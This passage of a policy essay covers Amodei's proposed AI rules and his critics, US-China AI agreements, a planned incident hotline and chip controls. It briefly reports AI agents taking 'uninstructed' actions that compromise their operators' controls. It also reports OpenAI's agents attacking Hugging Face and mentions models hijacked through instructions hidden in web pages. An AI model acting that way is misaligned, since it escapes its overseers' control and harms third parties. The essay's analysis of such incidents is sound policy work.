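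The cost of complying with the rules would favor large companies. If audits and tests cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.04% of the revenue of a $50 billion company but a fifth of the revenue of a $100 million one. Amodei would apply his rules only to companies at or near the frontier, which would exempt most small companies but not one about to catch up. However, a 60- to 90-day wait would most hurt the company with the best model, which may well be Anthropic. He also wants to let states pass stricter laws and to keep companies liable for damage caused by their carelessness, even if they followed the rules. According to Mynavi News, he would let authorities block models only under clear procedures. A company that mainly wanted protection from competitors would be unlikely to ask for all of these provisions.

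Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to dismiss, because officials who can stop training could also use that power to punish a president's critics. Courts and published standards would reduce this danger, though not eliminate it. But if the laboratories set the thresholds, as OpenAI proposes, the incumbents would be writing the rules themselves.

Other critics think Amodei is asking for too little. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate, so inspiring other companies to copy them does little to make up for speeding up the race. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," Casar wrote, as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei agrees that a law is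 needed but doesn't agree with the ban. Either law would bind only American companies, and Amodei puts their lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases.

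## Judging the agreements between Washington and Beijing

American laws can't slow Chinese developers, so a limit on both countries' developers has to come from the two governments. They have reached several understandings on AI since 2024, but none restricts what anyone may train, provides for inspection or sets a penalty for a breach. Either side can still judge each one by its wording, whether both governments have published it, and what the other side would gain from ignoring it.

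### What each government has put on record

| Understanding | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The same commitment, in Beijing's summary of the meeting |
| Dialogue, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on its "risks and benefits" | An "AI Dialogue" on its "risks and benefits" |
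| Incident channel, September 2026 | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Military decisions, November 2026 | Spoken only: no major operation without a human being involved | AI should always remain under human control |
| Guardrails, November 2026 | Spoken only: "some joint guardrails" | More communication and coordination on AI risks |

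The nuclear statement Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in Lima covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment in 2022, to keep humans involved in everything critical to "informing and executing" such a decision. A government could keep to the Lima wording and still use an AI system to warn its leader of incoming missiles, and the leader might have ten minutes to decide whether to believe the warning.

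The Lima statement is still fairly believable because neither side has much reason to break it. Both have missiles on submarines, and China has others on mobile launchers. Enough of these could survive a first strike that neither side needs a computer to fire them within seconds. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new dialogue's November round, still called the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

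Trump and Xi agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had held a first round of talks in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks did not continue after the American presidency changed hands. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the Geneva meeting as a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials.

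The September texts differ mainly in one term. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use his term. Xinhua's list of outcomes, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), keeps "AI". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The difference could matter in an emergency. If criminals in one country used an old, freely available model to attack a bank in the other, that would clearly be an AI incident, but officials could argue about whether it was a "super intelligence" incident.

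The governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that three days after the summit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue an important pathway for global AI and said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI.

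The military pledge rests on one official's remarks. Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, described the pledge in a television interview, which The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He gave two versions. In one, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", which would cover a drone choosing a target. In the other, nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement, which might cover only the order to begin a campaign.

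Neither government put the pledge in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi's published remark was broader and vaguer. He said the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, but he doesn't run the armed forces, and he was presenting the trip as a success. If China later ignored the pledge, it could say it had never agreed to his wording.

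Trump's announcement was even vaguer. He told reporters on 20 November that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the governments would negotiate them. He had been reluctant to add any guardrails in September, so his position has changed, but a Chinese planner could not yet rely on that change.

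### What counts as an incident

The incident channel is the most practical of these understandings, but neither government has published a design for it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November, the public statements still did not specify the threshold for an alert, who would staff the channel or what should happen afterward (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

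Experts interviewed by VOA expected different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would catch problems earlier, but it could also produce so many alerts that officials stopped taking them seriously.

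Negotiators might be tempted to borrow the American definition of an "SI control incident". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency published it in voluntary guidance on 16 October. The term covers significant "uninstructed" actions by AI agents that compromise their operator's controls. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, in The National Law Review, explains that it excludes anything an attacker directed the agent to do, such as by hiding instructions in a web page.

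That exclusion would be a mistake in an international alarm, though it makes sense for a laboratory that wants to know whether its own training went wrong. If criminals hijacked an American model and used it to shut down a Chinese hospital, the incident would fall outside the definition, but Chinese officials would have just as much reason to suspect the American government. Bessent has also mentioned terrorists and other non-state groups acquiring cyber and biological weapons, which could happen without any model disobeying instructions.

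Negotiators would do better to define an incident by its effects. A government would have to give warning, even before it knew the cause, if an AI system developed or run in its country had seriously harmed the other country, was about to do so, or had done something that the other country could mistake for an attack.

The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1971. They promised to tell each other immediately about any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war, and about any unidentified objects on their warning systems that could create such a risk. Under the second promise, a worried government was supposed to ask the other before assuming it was under attack. An AI channel needs the same rule, because the victim of a runaway agent will often notice it before the agent's owner does.

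### Who reports and who answers

A government can't pass on a warning it never received. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that the agents were probably its own. If the victim had been a Chinese electricity company, Beijing would have had a week to guess who was responsible, and even an honest American government could not have given it the answer.

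American companies have no federal duty to report such incidents. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, notes that a bill to require reporting has stalled in Congress and that the White House Accord with the companies sets no deadline for telling a regulator. The October guidance asks companies to share details voluntarily with centres at NIST and the National Security Agency, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. California requires companies to report incidents to state authorities within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

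Chinese officials have more power over companies, but no single office is in charge. Delo describes oversight split among the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the economic planning commission, the science ministry and others. Many of the best specialists work at research institutes that can't demand access to a company's strongest models, let alone its internal logs. A Chinese company might therefore report an incident quickly, but to an agency without the expertise to understand it.

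The channel also needs someone to answer it. The dialogue is currently part of the trade talks led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, as the Chinese commerce ministry explained in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Both men can reach their presidents quickly, but the next trade quarrel could interrupt the dialogue. The trade truce was extended by only two months beyond 10 November.

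China has cut off communication during disputes before, so a hotline that political leaders can choose not to answer is least reliable during a crisis. China cancelled several military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

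A permanent duty office in each country would be safer. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps within existing AI safety institutions. Melanie Sisson of Brookings adds that both leaders should quickly learn of an incident affecting nuclear command systems. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to set up such offices, called Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and opened them the following year with staff on duty around the clock. Xinhua reported that the American and Chinese militaries have also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. This could provide a second route if the first failed.

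### False warnings and silence

A government that receives a warning still has to decide whether to believe it. An attacker could call a deliberate attack an accident to delay the response, and a government embarrassed by a real accident could keep quiet.

Suppose that of every 100 damaging AI attacks that reach one country from the other, 80 are accidents and 20 are deliberate. The first two columns below show how often a government would warn of an accident and how often it would call a deliberate attack an accident. The other two show the probability that an attack was deliberate if the victim receives a warning and if it waits and receives none.

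| Accidents that bring a warning | Deliberate attacks called accidents | Chance of a deliberate attack after a warning | Chance after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 50% | 12% | 56% |
| 90% | 10% | 3% | 69% |

In the first line the channel is useless, because a warning is as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest government. As reporting becomes more reliable, warnings become more reassuring and silence more suspicious. In the second line, a government will probably look guilty if it stays silent only because a company was slow to inform it. Opening the channel before companies have to report to their own governments could therefore make some accidents more dangerous.

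Negotiators can discourage false warnings by requiring each warning to include technical details. The government giving the warning would have to identify the accounts and servers the agents used, explain how to block them, and preserve the logs for a later joint review. An honest government would want to hand over most of this anyway, but an attacker that did so would help stop its own attack, so a detailed warning is more credible.

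It is harder to prevent governments from hiding accidents. If a government rates the harm from reporting an accident, in embarrassment and lost secrets, at 3 points and the harm from being caught hiding one at 10, it will report only if it thinks the chance of being caught is above 30%. The chance is probably higher than that when an AI agent breaks into a foreign hospital, because the break-in leaves evidence there, but a near miss inside a laboratory leaves evidence only in the laboratory. The channel will therefore probably carry news of incidents that cross the border, but little about the failures that come before them.

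The Soviet Union did not publicly announce the April 1986 explosion at Chernobyl for two days, until after workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the radiation. Within five months governments had adopted a convention requiring early notification of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. Governments may not accept a strict duty to report AI accidents until a comparable one happens.

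Washington and Beijing could make honest warnings less risky by agreeing that neither side will publish a warning or use it as grounds for sanctions. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts depends on how well it protects sensitive information. Trust is low on this point. According to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, on 8 September of copying American models through "malicious campaigns", and said the Chinese government was probably aware. China called the accusation groundless. A Chinese official with a report about one of those firms might reasonably fear that Washington would use it as evidence.

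### Why human involvement is hard to inspect

Software settings and habits inside secret command centres determine whether a person takes part in a military decision. The same drone might recommend a target to an operator or fire without approval, and a technician could change the setting after inspectors left. Inspectors who stayed to watch would learn how the other side planned to fight, which most governments would not allow.

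Even complete access might not settle the matter, because a person can be involved without deciding anything. An officer who has to approve 100 targets in 20 minutes has 12 seconds for each. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders could come to rely on a machine's recommendations under wartime pressure unless governments clearly define which decisions humans must make.

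How far either side can trust the pledge depends on which version Bessent meant. Launching a major operation takes days or weeks of preparation, so waiting for a president's approval causes almost no delay. Both armies would probably keep a promise limited to such operations without inspectors, but it would change little, since neither is likely to let a computer start a war on purpose. A promise about every military decision would change a great deal but be much harder to believe. Liao says the Chinese army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies, and a ship under attack by dozens of missiles may not have time to consult anyone.

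The pledge can still help in a crisis. A government that attacks deliberately might blame a malfunction, but once it has promised that people will make these decisions, it can't use that excuse without admitting that it broke its promise. A government that honestly reports a malfunction makes the same admission, so the two governments should agree that promptly reporting a malfunction will not count as a breach.

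The pledge may also influence decisions inside each military. An officer or lawyer who objects to a system that fires without approval can cite their president's promise. The Pentagon already publishes a directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase almost as flexible as "major military operation". If China published its own rule, and each side explained what it meant by a major operation, they would at least know which conduct to object to. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* on 28 November that neither government had explained how the pledge would work.

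A state can also benefit from keeping this promise even when its rival doesn't. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm. An automatic response would not have made the Soviet Union safer, whether or not the United States had automated its own.

### Chip controls as pressure and as obstacle

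On 16 November, three days before the meeting in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips. The rules limit remote access to these chips, including through foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* described the rules as interim. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

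Bessent told his interviewer that the military pledge had nothing to do with competition and that an American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. American officials had already kept chip controls out of the September talks, according to the Russian-language article *США предложили Китаю экстренно сообщать об опасных инцидентах с ИИ* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said at a panel discussion that the modest September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up.

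Chinese views vary more than the official protests suggest. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization, told Global Times that the United States had introduced "negative factors" and needed to address them. But before the September summit, Xiao Qian (肖茜, 2026), a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argued in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* that talks could manage shared risks and build technical confidence without ending the rivalry. Brookings lists the link between the dialogue and chip controls among the issues the governments still need to settle.

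Both sides are partly right. The incident channel doesn't depend on friendship, because each country wants to avoid an accidental war however hard they compete. But the controls do affect what China would gain from keeping a limit on training.

Under the shared payoffs, deterring a rival tempted by a prize of 100 requires a 78% chance of timely detection. If chip controls reduce the value of an open race to China from 10 to 5, the required chance falls slightly, to 74%, because China is now worse off if its cheating is caught in time. But if the controls continue under the agreement and also reduce the value of restraint to China from 30 to 20, the required chance rises to 84%.

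Schelling's point about threats and assurances implies that chip controls are useful pressure only if China expects relief in return for accepting limits. Keeping chips out of the talks prevents negotiators from bargaining the controls away, but it also means the Americans are asking for nothing in exchange for lifting them.

The controls may also weaken with time. Trump said he would accept selling China no chips at all, but that China would then make its own. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they were allowed to buy while they tried to develop replacements, though he thought they were probably many years behind. If they succeed, the United States will lose its influence over their supply. It will also find their computing harder to count, because outsiders can inspect a data centre in Malaysia where a Chinese company rents chips more easily than one in Inner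 Mongolia.

Supporters of the controls can reply that fewer chips in China make a secret training run harder, which is true while the controls work. The best time to trade some of the controls for inspections is therefore probably before China can replace the chips they block. No American official has publicly offered this trade, and a president who did would have to explain to Congress why he was strengthening a rival.

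### A duty to report as the next step

Trump and Xi confirmed in September that they would meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, as Stan reported, so any progress at the summit is more likely to be a bilateral text than a commitment by all members. The dialogue's next round was due in November, and Bessent expected it to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models.

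Washington and Beijing would add the most credibility now by each legally requiring developers to report dangerous cross-border incidents to a named office within 24 hours. The two governments could then sign a short protocol, with the same text in both languages, that commits each office to warn the other. Each government could read the other's law, see who worked in its office and test the warning system with a drill. The first drill could use an incident that is already public, such as the attack on Hugging Face, so that neither side would reveal anything new.

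Each side would learn more about the other's plans if both gave notice of large training runs, but both would have to disclose work they consider secret, and neither has shown any sign of agreeing. A duty on companies to report to their own government is easier to accept because each government would want this information even if it had no rival. It would also fix the weakness in the table above, where a government looks guilty because its own companies didn't tell it what they were doing.

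The American companies might object that reports would expose their failures to lawsuits, competitors and Chinese intelligence. The law could protect a company that reported promptly and limit the warning sent abroad to what the victim needed to stop the damage. A company might also avoid looking for incidents it would have to report, so the law would need to require monitoring. Sceptics of China will add that Chinese officials can ignore regulations more easily than American officials can. That is a fair objection, but if a Chinese office failed to warn of an incident and the victims later traced it, the United States would learn that the office was ignoring the rules and would have lost little.

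Congress has not passed the bill, so the president might try to create the duty by executive order. Biden used an order in 2023 to make developers report on their most powerful models, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, so China would have good reason to trust a statute more.

The strongest objection to a duty to warn about accidents is that it doesn't restrain anyone. Two governments could report every incident promptly and still race to build a system that neither could control. A maximalist would also accept the duty, because it wants to avoid an accidental war, so the other side would learn little about its aims from its compliance. But the two sides would gain a working office, an agreed vocabulary and a record of which warnings proved true, and inspectors would need all three if the governments ever agreed to limit training.
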